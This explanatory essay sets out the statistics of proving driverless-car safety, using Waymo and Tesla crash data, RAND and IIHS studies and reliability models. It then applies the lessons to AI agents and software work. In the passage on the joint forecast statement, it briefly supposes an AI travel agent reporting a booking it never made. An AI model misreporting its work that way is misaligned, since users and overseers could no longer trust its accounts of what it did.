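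Waymo restricted freeway driving again and updated its cars between June 16 and 29. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car down in them. The improvement seems to have lasted about three months, since the next recall lists no new incidents until October. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6, and three more times on November 9. The next day another car tried to get past police who were holding back traffic, and briefly drove on to the shoulder.

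Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles added a freeway ban to Waymo's permit on November 11. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in all five areas where it had offered them, which Aguilar Prieto lists as the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The recall that followed covered the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries involving closed lanes, but at the end of November it had no final fix and was still keeping its cars off freeways.

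Supervised driving should have been able to reveal this failure safely, because a test driver who saw the cones would have taken over. Engineers can also put cones in a simulator, and some planners already train in simulated construction zones. The difficulty is presumably that crews lay out closures in many ways, and the same cones can mean different things on different nights.

Of the 24 incidents counted in the two recalls, 15 happened on just three days. A human driver who misreads a closure usually makes the mistake alone, but Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so if one misreads a layout, the next is likely to as well. This repetition is a fleet problem, separate from the driving error that starts it. Waymo might be able to prevent much of it, even before the cars learn to understand cones, by closing a road to the others as soon as one makes a mistake there.

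Waymo responded similarly after an empty car drove into floodwater on April 20, 2026. The car was on a 40-mile-an-hour road and had slowed after detecting water that might be too deep, but it didn't stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo began keeping its cars off fast roads that same day, at times and places where flooding was likely. The single incident led to a recall of 3,791 cars. This kind of remedy is fast because it limits where and when the cars drive instead of improving their ability.

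### Why new failures keep coming

Of these failures, only the trouble with fire crews clearly depended on the driver's seat being empty. The honking and the blackout problems required many cars operating at once with nobody on board to step in. The buses, the hidden officer, the flood and the cones tested ordinary driving skill, so a supervised car could have failed at them too. Driverless operation helped reveal those failures mainly by letting the cars cover more distance, since Waymo could hardly have afforded a paid driver in every car for more than 200 million miles.

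A small model shows what distance can and can't reveal. Suppose a car still fails in 200 kinds of event. Each of the first 100 kinds occurs once in 10 million miles on average, and each of the other 100 occurs once in a billion. If the events are independent, the chance that a fleet has met a given kind after *M* miles is

1 − e^(−*M*/*K*)

where *K* is the average number of miles between events of that kind. After 200 million miles, *M*/*K* is 20 for the commoner kinds, so the fleet has almost certainly met them all. For the rarer kinds it is 0.2, which gives a chance of 18%, so the fleet has met about 18 of the 100. The table assumes that engineers fix each kind for good as soon as a car has met it.

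| Miles driven so far | Commoner kinds met | Rarer kinds met | Average distance to the next failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 0 | 110,000 miles |
| 10 million | 63 | 1 | 260,000 miles |
| 50 million | 99 | 5 | 6.2 million miles |
| 200 million | 100 | 18 | 12 million miles |
| 1 billion | 100 | 63 | 27 million miles |

Early miles reduce failures far more than later ones. Increasing the total from 10 million to 50 million miles makes failures about 23 times rarer, while a further 20-fold increase, to a billion miles, makes them only about four times rarer still. The fleet would have to drive about 4.6 billion miles to meet 99 of the 100 rarer kinds, which would take more than 20 years at Waymo's pace in the spring of 2026.

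The model also explains why the news can look bad while the cars improve. During 2023 Waymo drove roughly 140,000 driverless miles a week. At that pace, a fleet that had already driven a million miles would encounter a new failure every five or six days. By the spring of 2026 Waymo was driving 3.9 million miles a week, and a fleet that had already driven 200 million miles would encounter one about every three weeks. A new failure has become about 110 times less likely on each mile, but the public still hears about new failures a quarter as often because Waymo drives about 28 times as many miles.

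The rates of Waymo's actual failures changed over time. Opening freeways to the public gave the fleet many more chances to meet freeway roadworks, and 200 million miles spent mostly on city streets had provided little evidence of how the cars would handle them. The honking had no fixed rate per mile because it became more likely as the lot filled up. The August 2025 software release introduced a new failure after the cars had already driven about 100 million miles.

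The most important assumption is that every fix works. If the fixes for just ten of the more common kinds of problem did not work, then at 200 million miles the car would fail about once every 920,000 miles instead of once every 12 million, and those ten problems would cause more than 90% of its failures. The problems with school buses and closed lanes both recurred after a fix. By the end of November 2026, Waymo had known for more than seven months that its cars drove into freeway construction zones, but it still had no lasting fix.

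## How many miles does it take to show that a driverless car is safe?

Judging whether Waymo's cars are safe requires comparing their crash rate with that of human drivers. A list of Waymo's failures isn't enough, because human drivers also misread road closures and drive into floodwater. The number of miles needed for the comparison depends mainly on how rare the crashes are.

Suppose a fleet has some kind of crash at an average rate of *r* per mile, and each crash is independent of the others. The chance of driving one mile without a crash is 1 − *r*, so the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)^*n*. For rare crashes, this is almost exactly

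e^(−*rn*)

The chance falls to 5% when *rn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is very close to 3. The fleet therefore needs

*n* ≈ 3/*r*

miles without a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its true rate is below *r*. A fleet with a rate of *r* or higher would get that far without a crash no more than one time in twenty. Any crash along the way raises the requirement, to about 4.7/*r* miles after one crash, 6.3/*r* after two and 7.8/*r* after three.

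The formula assumes that crashes are independent, which is doubtful for cars that share software. Most of Waymo's drives into closed freeway lanes happened on three days. If serious crashes clustered like that, a fleet would need more miles than the formula gives.

### Fatal crashes

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, estimates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are no more deadly than human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

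That is the easiest case, because it assumes no deaths at all. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to show that it is better than human drivers by some fraction *A*. If *H* is the human rate, their formula simplifies to

*n* ≈ 6.2 × (1 − *A*) / (*A*²*H*)

for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A car that is 20% safer than people needs about 11 billion miles, and one that is 5% safer needs 215 billion. Small improvements take so long to prove because the number of deaths varies by chance, and that variation hides a small difference until the numbers are very large.

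Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling the cars. Fleets have grown a great deal since then. Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the spring of 2026. At that rate, driving 275 million miles takes about 16 months, but driving 11 billion would still take about 55 years.

A more recent human crash rate makes safety somewhat easier to show. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted human drivers' crashes in the metropolitan areas where Waymo operated between 2021 and 2024. Excluding freeways, people drove 222 billion miles and were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet needs to drive 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

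The rate is twice RAND's partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, whereas RAND counted deaths. Waymo uses national figures to explain why counting vehicles is the right way to judge a fleet. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, so comparing a fleet's crashes per mile with the national number of crashes per mile makes an average fleet look almost 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

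Large safety improvements take far fewer miles to prove than small ones. If a car were really 80% safer than the rate of 2.2, a test of about 290 million miles would have a better than 80% chance of showing that it was safer than human drivers. If the car were only 20% safer, the test would need 5.6 billion miles.

### Crashes that happen more often

Most crashes are not fatal, and the more common kinds provide evidence in fewer miles. The table applies the 3/*r* rule to the human fatal-crash rate from Teoh and colleagues and to three human rates that Waymo uses for comparison.

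| Kind of crash | Human rate per million miles | Crash-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 0.022 | 136 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

A fleet's operator can therefore show that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do long before it can show that they kill fewer. Fewer injuries don't necessarily mean fewer deaths, since a car might avoid hundreds of minor collisions and still have a rare fault that kills someone.

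### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's researchers have published comparisons of its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, one in 2024 covering 7.1 million driverless miles and one in 2025 covering 56.7 million. The company now updates the results on its website using much the same method. It counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. The human crash rates come from police records and traffic estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights these rates toward the parts of each county where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile.

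The latest analysis, which Waymo announced in September 2026, covers 271 million miles in five metropolitan areas. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

These percentages correspond to about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, and three serious crashes where they would have had 58. Even with only three serious crashes, the formula gives 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 86% below the human rate. Waymo relies on police reports to classify serious crashes and marks a case as unknown until it gets the report, so the count may rise, but five would still be a 91% reduction.

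The reduction in injury crashes varies a great deal with the type of crash.

| Type of crash | Injury crashes, human drivers | Injury crashes, Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

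Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most of them Waymo's car is probably the one in front, which limits how many better driving software can prevent. In the smaller sample that Teoh and colleagues examined, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo cars 13 times, and Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles twice.

### Are average drivers the right benchmark?

The human crash rates include drivers who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human standard "way too low" in its coverage of the IIHS study, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it doesn't make a car safe. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

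A rough calculation suggests that a stricter benchmark would not change the conclusion. According to Kalra and Paddock's report, alcohol, distraction and fatigue play a part in at most 53.5% of fatal crashes. If the same share applies to serious crashes, removing those involving these factors would lower the human total from 58 to 27. Waymo's total of three would still be 89% lower. The report's figures are more than ten years old, but they would have to be badly wrong to close the gap.

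Waymo's choice of location matters more for ordinary injuries. It puts the human injury rate at 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, and San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,024 injury crashes in the comparison. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate for the San Francisco area at 1.27, but their area includes Oakland and other places around the bay. Waymo focuses on the dense streets where its cars mostly drive, which seems fairer. Waymo also raises the human rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction would be 74%.

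In a deliberately harsh comparison, Waymo's own injury rate, which includes minor and alleged injuries, is still about 55% below the unadjusted human rate of 1.49 that Teoh and colleagues found across all their areas. So although the exact size of the benefit is uncertain, there isn't much doubt that it exists.

### Roads, hours and empty seats

Waymo's cars drive in less varied conditions than people do. Analysts object that the cars stay on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). None of the cities in the analysis gets much snow. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, so the comparison doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are safe on the freeways it withdrew from in November.

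Differences in road speed and time of day could bias the comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers in opposite directions. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, though the police records often omit the limit. If Waymo's cars spend more of their time on slow streets, they should have fewer severe crashes for that reason alone. But 41% of their crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. Crash rates are higher late at night, and Waymo can't adjust for this because the traffic estimates don't include the hour. If its cars drive more at night than people do, the comparison makes them look less safe than they are.

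Many robotaxis are also empty when they crash, which lowers the number of injuries without any improvement in driving. Of the 64 crashes by driverless Waymo cars that Teoh and colleagues analysed, 31 involved an empty car. But whether an airbag deploys depends mainly on the force of the impact, and Waymo's airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as its injury crashes, so empty seats probably explain only a small part of the drop in injury crashes.

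### Independent and insurers' evidence

The IIHS study is valuable because a company that publishes its own safety record could choose flattering definitions. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 977 incidents that driverless-car companies had reported to NHTSA by the end of 2024. They judged for each whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a company's name. Only 22% of the crashes left after exclusions met that standard, even counting the doubtful ones.

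By this measure, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers over 50 million driverless miles, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. The rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but it was based on two crashes.

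The study isn't wholly independent of Waymo, which supplied the mileage and wrote the crash descriptions. Teoh and Kidd have also written guidelines for such studies with Waymo researchers. Still, two very different methods, deciding case by case which crashes count and adjusting human rates for unreported crashes, gave nearly the same answer on injuries. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepted that the cars are safer "on a limited scale" but called the federal data collection inadequate. No national rule requires companies to report their miles, so nobody could do the same study for a company that keeps them private.

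Insurance claims also avoid the problem of unreported crashes, because people who want compensation have a reason to file a claim. Swiss Re, a large reinsurer that worked with Waymo, found that over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers. It also compared Waymo with people driving the newest cars, which have better safety equipment than the average car.

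None of this shows whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million miles, but average human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of the same result. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes. Waymo could show a lower rate at 95% confidence only if its cars had at most one over that distance, but the company reports three crashes in a category that combines deaths with serious injuries, so the total doesn't show how many were fatal.

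### Tesla's supervised miles

Tesla has far more miles, but people supervised nearly all of them. In its European safety dossier, Tesla compares cars using FSD with Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Major collisions were 69% less frequent with FSD on arterial roads, 50% less on the streets that connect to them and 40% less on local streets.

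Against Teslas without active safety features, the same reductions are 90%, 74% and 71%. The choice of comparison group therefore matters a lot, since on arterial roads FSD has roughly a third as many collisions as the first group but a tenth as many as the second. Motorhead objects to Tesla's advertised claim of nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, and these figures show how much of such a gap could come from the car's other equipment.

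People also choose when to turn FSD on. They may prefer to drive themselves in heavy rain or through a confusing junction, which would leave the software with the easier miles. Tesla acknowledges that it doesn't control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that the comparison can't establish cause and effect.

An even bigger limitation is that the figures measure the software and an attentive person together. Tesla itself argues that regulators should not judge FSD's safety by its manoeuvres alone, because the driver's ability to take over is part of the design. That is a reasonable defence of a driver-assistance system, but it means we can't use billions of supervised miles to work out how often the same software would crash with nobody watching.

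### Federal reports with the story removed

Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA if a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Motorhead counts 950 such Tesla crashes in which an airbag deployed between January and September 2026, up from about 350 in the same months of 2025. Tesla's supervised mileage also grew, though Motorhead argues that it grew more slowly. The shift from highways to city streets can't explain much of the increase, because highway crashes also rose by 160%. The reports also cover Tesla's simpler Autopilot system, so the increase doesn't give a crash rate for FSD.

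Outsiders can't easily find out more, because Tesla withholds the description of the crash in 99.9% of its reports. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla also withholds the software version and whether the system should operate on that road. Tesla calls this confidential business information. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their descriptions.

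Tesla files about 85% of the industry's reports on driver assistance. Lambert points out that this isn't necessarily a sign of danger, since Tesla's customers probably use such systems for more miles than any other company's. But without the crash descriptions, nobody outside the company and the government can tell a Tesla that ran a red light from one that another driver hit while it was stationary. Reporters have resorted to matching the times and places in the reports to local news. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the latest cases from that investigation. Matching reports to news can establish that particular deaths occurred with a system switched on, but it can't establish the rate of such deaths.

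### Tesla's driverless miles

Compton reported Tesla's claim of "zero notable incidents" in its first 380,000 driverless miles. Under the 3/*r* rule, even taken at face value, that record rules out only rates above one notable incident per 127,000 miles or so (380,000 divided by three), at 95% confidence. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, so they would have roughly a 24% chance of driving 380,000 miles without one.

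"Notable incident" is also Tesla's own category. Motorhead's count of the federal reports shows three driverless crashes a month from May to July, so there had been at least six by the end of June. They may all have been trivial, but the 3/*r* rule works only if someone defines an event before looking at the record. Otherwise, a company can always find a category in which it has no events yet.

By the end of September, Tesla's driverless cars had been in 24 crashes over nearly 2 million miles. They drove about 400,000 miles up to the end of July, about 600,000 in August and about a million in September. Their crash rate fell from roughly one per 45,000 miles in the first period to one per 65,000 in August and one per 165,000 in September. With so few crashes, the improvement could be partly luck. Motorhead describes a surge, with nine crashes in August and six in September, and argues that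 crashes rose faster than miles, but for driverless cars they rose more slowly.

Waymo had one reported crash per 134,000 driverless miles through 2024 in Teoh and colleagues' data, compared with about one per 80,000 for Tesla. Waymo had to report contact too slight to be reportable under the current rules, so Tesla's record looks somewhat worse than these rates suggest. But Teoh and colleagues excluded crashes in car parks and on other private property, and Tesla's total may include some. A remote worker was driving the car in three of the crashes since Tesla began removing its monitors in January, so the software may not have been at fault in those.

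Motorhead mentions one injury among the driverless crashes. If that is the only one, Tesla can rule out rates above about 2.4 injury crashes per million miles. Its taxis would then be demonstrably safer than human drivers by Waymo's human benchmark for Austin, which is 3.25. Teoh and colleagues calculated a human rate of 1.42 for the Austin area, and by that rate the data would not show whether the taxis are safer. The lower rate may be the better comparison, since Tesla's taxis have often covered only outlying areas.

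### Can other tests replace the miles?

Tesla's European dossier also reports more than 230,000 scenario tests in six cities. Each test is an encounter with something like a crosswalk or a roundabout, and none produced a "safety-critical event". By the same rule, such events happen in fewer than about one in 77,000 encounters. If a car has ten encounters in a mile of city driving, that limit is only one event per 7,700 miles. Scenario tests reduce the miles needed when engineers choose situations much harder than ordinary driving, but then, as with simulation, someone has to know how often those situations occur on real roads.

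Another approach is to count surrogate measures, events that are more common than crashes and should correlate with them, such as emergency braking. Tesla found that the automatic brakes activated 74% to 84% less often with FSD than in cars that people drove with active safety features. But major collisions fell by only 40% to 69%, so using braking to predict collisions would have overestimated the reduction.

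For Waymo, the more common crashes have understated the improvement in serious ones. Police-reportable crashes fell by 68% in the IIHS study, injury crashes by about 82% in Waymo's latest analysis and serious crashes by 95%. The reduction was larger for worse crashes, which gives some reason to hope that deaths have fallen too. But the ratio between common and rare events isn't fixed, so a new company can't use it to avoid driving the miles needed to show that its cars are safe. Each surrogate measure has to be checked against real crashes, preferably for the same kind of car.

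Kalra and Paddock favoured combining simulation, scenario tests and small public trials, while accepting that some uncertainty would remain. They also wanted regulations that change as evidence comes in. Keeping a safer car off the road until its safety is proven leaves people exposed to the greater risk from human drivers in the meantime.

### Does a software update reset the count?

Strictly speaking, a crash record describes only the software that produced it. A new version can be worse in some respect than the old one, as shown by the update that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses. Waymo's crash rate over 271 million miles is an average across many versions, some of which the company retired years ago.

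A large fleet can quickly reveal a large increase in common crashes after a software update. Suppose an update stays on the road for eight weeks and covers 31 million miles. At Waymo's present rate, there would be about 21 injury crashes. If the update doubled the risk, there would be about 42, far too many to attribute to chance. An increase of a fifth would add only about four crashes and would probably go unnoticed. Serious crashes are so rare that even a doubling of their rate could go undetected for years.

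Waymo releases each software version once it meets the company's own approval criteria, then uses the crash record to check that the approval process works. If many versions pass the same process and all turn out to be safe, that is some reason to trust the next one. In March 2026, after 170 million miles, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and it reported the same figure in June, after 220 million. The cumulative figure is still 82% at 271 million miles, so the latest 100 million can't have been much worse than the rest. But this record is evidence about Waymo's testing as well as its cars, so another company can't use it to show that its own cars are safe.

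### Safe before anyone can know

A driverless car can be safe for years before there are enough miles to prove it. Suppose Waymo's cars had been perfect when the Phoenix service opened to the public in October 2020, and had never hurt anyone since. Waymo passed a million driverless miles in early 2023, so it would have taken more than two years to show that the cars caused fewer injuries than human drivers. Proof for serious injuries, which needs 14 million miles, would have come in the first half of 2024, and proof for deaths, which needs 136 million, in the autumn of 2025.

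Waymo spent part of that wait improving its cars, which weren't perfect in 2020. But at the pace its fleet grew, proving the cars safe would have taken five years even if they had needed no improvement. Driving more cars from the start would have shortened the wait but exposed more people to a car that nobody yet knew was safe. Tesla now faces the same choice. Even if its software is already as safe as Waymo's, Tesla would need nearly five years to drive 136 million miles at the pace of its best week as of mid-October.

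## What does the driving case imply for AI that exists only as software?

A car has to drive every mile in real time, on roads where a mistake can kill someone. An AI that works only on computers can make thousands of attempts at once, and many of its mistakes waste only electricity. Some software may therefore need far less time than the years Waymo took to prove its cars safe. But software could need just as long if its mistakes are serious and nobody can spot them in advance.

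### Agents, offices and AI companies

In their essay for Knight Columbia, Narayanan and Kapoor apply the driving argument to work that is consequential and hard to simulate, and they extend it to software agents that book travel or deal with customers. A wrong booking is far less serious than a crash, but they think it is still serious enough that agents can't easily learn by making mistakes on real customers. They don't apply the argument to all software, and they accept that language models have made a translation program almost trivial to build.

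Agents also lack organisations' unwritten knowledge, which isn't on any website, such as the fact that a particular client always pays late and the accounts department doesn't mind. Pooling lessons from many firms would help, but firms may not want to give AI companies sensitive data, and in healthcare the law may forbid it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even stricter limits on gaining new knowledge about drugs or economic policy, because that requires experiments on people.

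The forecasters at the AI Futures Project answer that the pace of AI progress will depend much more on the most aggressive users of AI than on cautious ones. Their scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use the newest models and already use them in their own research. If this speeds up the research enough, much more capable AI could exist before most hospitals have finished testing current models. The forecasters add that individuals often don't wait for their institutions to adopt AI, citing a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

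Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that self-improving AI would still face bottlenecks outside the system that better technical design can't remove. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does start to improve itself. The disagreement is partly about whether the feedback loop in AI research is closer to AlphaZero's or Waymo's. It is closer to AlphaZero's if a company can find out whether a new method works by running it and measuring the result. But if useful AI has to be shaped by work inside real organisations, faster research would mostly produce better models that still have to go through the slow feedback loop of deployment.

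The two camps agree on more than this suggests. In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the forecasters signed a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, faster and more cheaply. Until that exists, all five expect AI to spread like a normal technology, with industries handing over tasks as they become convinced that AI is reliable. They also agree that the world would not be normal if someone deployed strong AGI within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build it in a laboratory, because it would need a feedback loop with the real world, whereas the forecasters expect it to follow from automating AI research.

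All five expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but they disagreed about how much this would reveal about real work. None would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. It might do well on average but occasionally make a mistake no travel agent would, such as reporting a booking it never made. They attributed this to the long tail of errors, which is also a problem for self-driving cars, and expected AI to be useful sooner where a person can check the work. The forecasters thought these flaws would probably disappear within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor thought it would take much longer.

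### The march of nines

Karpathy, Tesla's former AI chief, thinks much software will follow the same path as cars. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described riding around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014. The drive was perfect, and he thought at the time that the technology was very close.

Andrej Karpathy calls the work that follows a successful demonstration a "march of nines". Working 90% of the time is the first nine, 99% is the second and 99.9% is the third, and each nine takes the same amount of work. He estimates that his team achieved two or three nines in his five years at Tesla. This experience also lengthened his forecast for AI in general. Fortune (2025) reported his view that human-level AI was at least a decade away.

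Karpathy thinks software that a large company relies on needs the same care as a car, because a mistake could leak the personal details of hundreds of millions of people. He doesn't think casual programming needs many nines of reliability. Patel pointed out that a human driver makes a serious mistake about once every seven years. A coding agent that wrote code without stopping would do seven years' worth of work much sooner, so at the same error rate it would make serious mistakes more often.

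Patel also objected to the comparison on the grounds that much of the time spent on cars went into basic perception and common sense, which developers can now get from a language model. Putting AI to work in a new field might then be like moving a finished self-driving system to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't fully convinced, because language models still had many gaps. The history of self-driving cars mostly supports Patel, since the cars improved a lot when deep learning arrived from outside the industry.

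Patel's other objections concerned hardware. A car's computer must react immediately, which limits the size of its model, and each additional robotaxi requires buying another car, whereas another copy of a program costs very little. Karpathy conceded the general point, saying that bits are "a million times easier" than anything physical. He still expects software to have equivalents of the remote workers who help robotaxis, the legal and insurance problems, and the people who sabotage the cars.

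### A hundred steps in a row

An agent's work usually takes many steps, and one bad step can ruin the rest. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and failures are independent, the chance of completing *n* steps without a failure is *p*^*n*.

| Success per step | Over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

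If one wrong step ruins a task, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time fails most 100-step tasks. But each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, lets it attempt tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Suppose each nine takes two years. An agent that starts at 99% has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, and six years later it has the same chance of finishing one of about 69,000 steps. This progress looks slow to a company that needs a 100-step task done almost perfectly, but extremely fast to someone who measures the longest task an agent can finish half the time.

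The table assumes that nothing catches a failed step. Suppose instead that a check detects every failure, and the agent can undo the step and retry it once. If each attempt succeeds 99% of the time, both attempts fail once in 10,000 steps. The chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 99%, with no improvement in the model.

Real checks miss some failures. If a check catches a fraction *c* of them and never rejects good work, then even with unlimited retries the chance that a step ends correctly is

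*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

With *p* at 99% and a check that catches nine failures in ten, retrying raises the success rate per step to 99.9%, which gives a 90% chance of finishing 100 steps. More retries can't raise the rate per step to 99.99%. If the check catches only half of the failures, the chance of finishing 100 steps is about 60%.

Retries also help less when the failures have a common cause. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions will probably misunderstand them again, much as one Waymo car after another misread the same closed lanes. And some steps can't be retried at all. An agent can rerun a calculation, but it can't unsend an email or take back a payment that a fraudster has already withdrawn.

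### Four kinds of work

These conditions vary widely between tasks, even among those an AI does entirely on a computer. The table compares driving with three such tasks and with drug testing, which requires patients even though AI can design the drugs on a computer.

| Task | What an error costs | Can anyone undo it? | Can a machine check success? | Who has to agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | Up to several lives | No | Partly, in simulation | Regulators, in some places |
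| Proving a theorem | Computing time, or a withdrawn paper | Yes | Yes, if the proof is formal | Nobody |
| Patching code that has tests | Anything from a failed test to a data leak | Usually, but not a leak | Partly | Whoever maintains the code |
| Running a customer's account | Money, privacy or the customer | Often, if someone notices | Rarely | The business and its customer |
| Testing a drug | Patients' health or lives | Often not | No | Regulators, ethics committees and patients |

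Proving a theorem hardly depends on deployment in any of the four senses. A model can learn by attempting proofs and having a program check them. The same program finds errors and provides evidence that the result is right on the day the model finishes. Because the program would also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind, but they can do that without anyone using the theorem.

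Code with tests offers similar practice, but the tests cover only what somebody thought to test. A patch can pass all of them and still break the program for customers with an unusual printer. Software therefore has the same discovery dependence as driving, where a simulator can't reveal situations its designers left out. But a software company can send a patch to 1% of its customers, watch for complaints and reverse it within minutes, so a round of testing that takes years for cars may take days for software.

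Even when AI exists only as software, putting its work to use can be slow. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that AI accounts for most of that year's rise in reported flaws in cURL and OpenSSL, two programs that much of the internet relies on, but only a small share of the rise for Firefox and Microsoft. Databases of flaws that attackers have exploited grew much more slowly than databases of known flaws, so finding more flaws has not brought an equal rise in attacks. But even a perfect patch written by AI would protect a hospital's computers only once the hospital installed it and restarted them.

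Running a customer's account fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument much better. OpenAI advertises that its GPT-6 Astra model can update customer records and fill in online forms. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI uses a computer, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. If that score meant that 27 tasks in 100 failed, a business couldn't let the model manage accounts unsupervised. It also couldn't rely on a machine to find the failures, because nobody can write a complete test for a well-run account. The business might not learn that it had annoyed a customer until the customer left a year later.

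However, an employee can approve each email before the agent sends it, much as a driver supervises a self-driving car. Corrections from thousands of employees could teach the agent a lot with little risk, and Tesla tries to learn from its customers in the same way. So an agent may learn quickly even if it needs real use to learn. The AI Futures Project notes that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day. If each conversation counted as a mile, ChatGPT would finish the 100-million-mile round of the made-up schedule in less than a day. The comparison is generous, because a conversation seldom records whether the advice worked.

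Proof could also come quickly. By the 3/*r* rule, a company needs 300,000 accounts without a leak to show that its agent leaks private data in fewer than one in 100,000 accounts. A bank could reach that number in weeks, but it would expose 300,000 customers to an unproven agent, so it would probably start with fewer, and privacy law might require it to.

Drug testing depends more on deployment than driving does. Engineers can simulate a street far better than anyone can simulate a patient, so researchers have to run trials to learn whether a drug works. AI might still save a great deal of time by choosing better drugs to test. If one candidate in ten works, a company needs ten trials on average to find a good drug, compared with two if one in two works. But even a very capable AI can't shorten the five years needed to measure whether patients survive that long.

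AI research, on which the forecasters' argument depends, falls somewhere between writing code and handling a customer's account. A failed experiment uses computing time, which can be expensive, but it harms nobody. A machine can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error, and no regulator has to approve the attempt. Judgments about which experiments are worth running and what a surprising result means are harder to check.

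### Mathematics before release

In October 2026 OpenAI published 372 results on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. An unreleased internal model produced them, almost all with a single agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). In August an unreleased version of Astra had already solved ten problems for about $2,000 worth of computing at OpenAI's prices, according to an announcement quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. On November 20 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) compares the effect on mathematicians to what professional Go players felt after AlphaGo.

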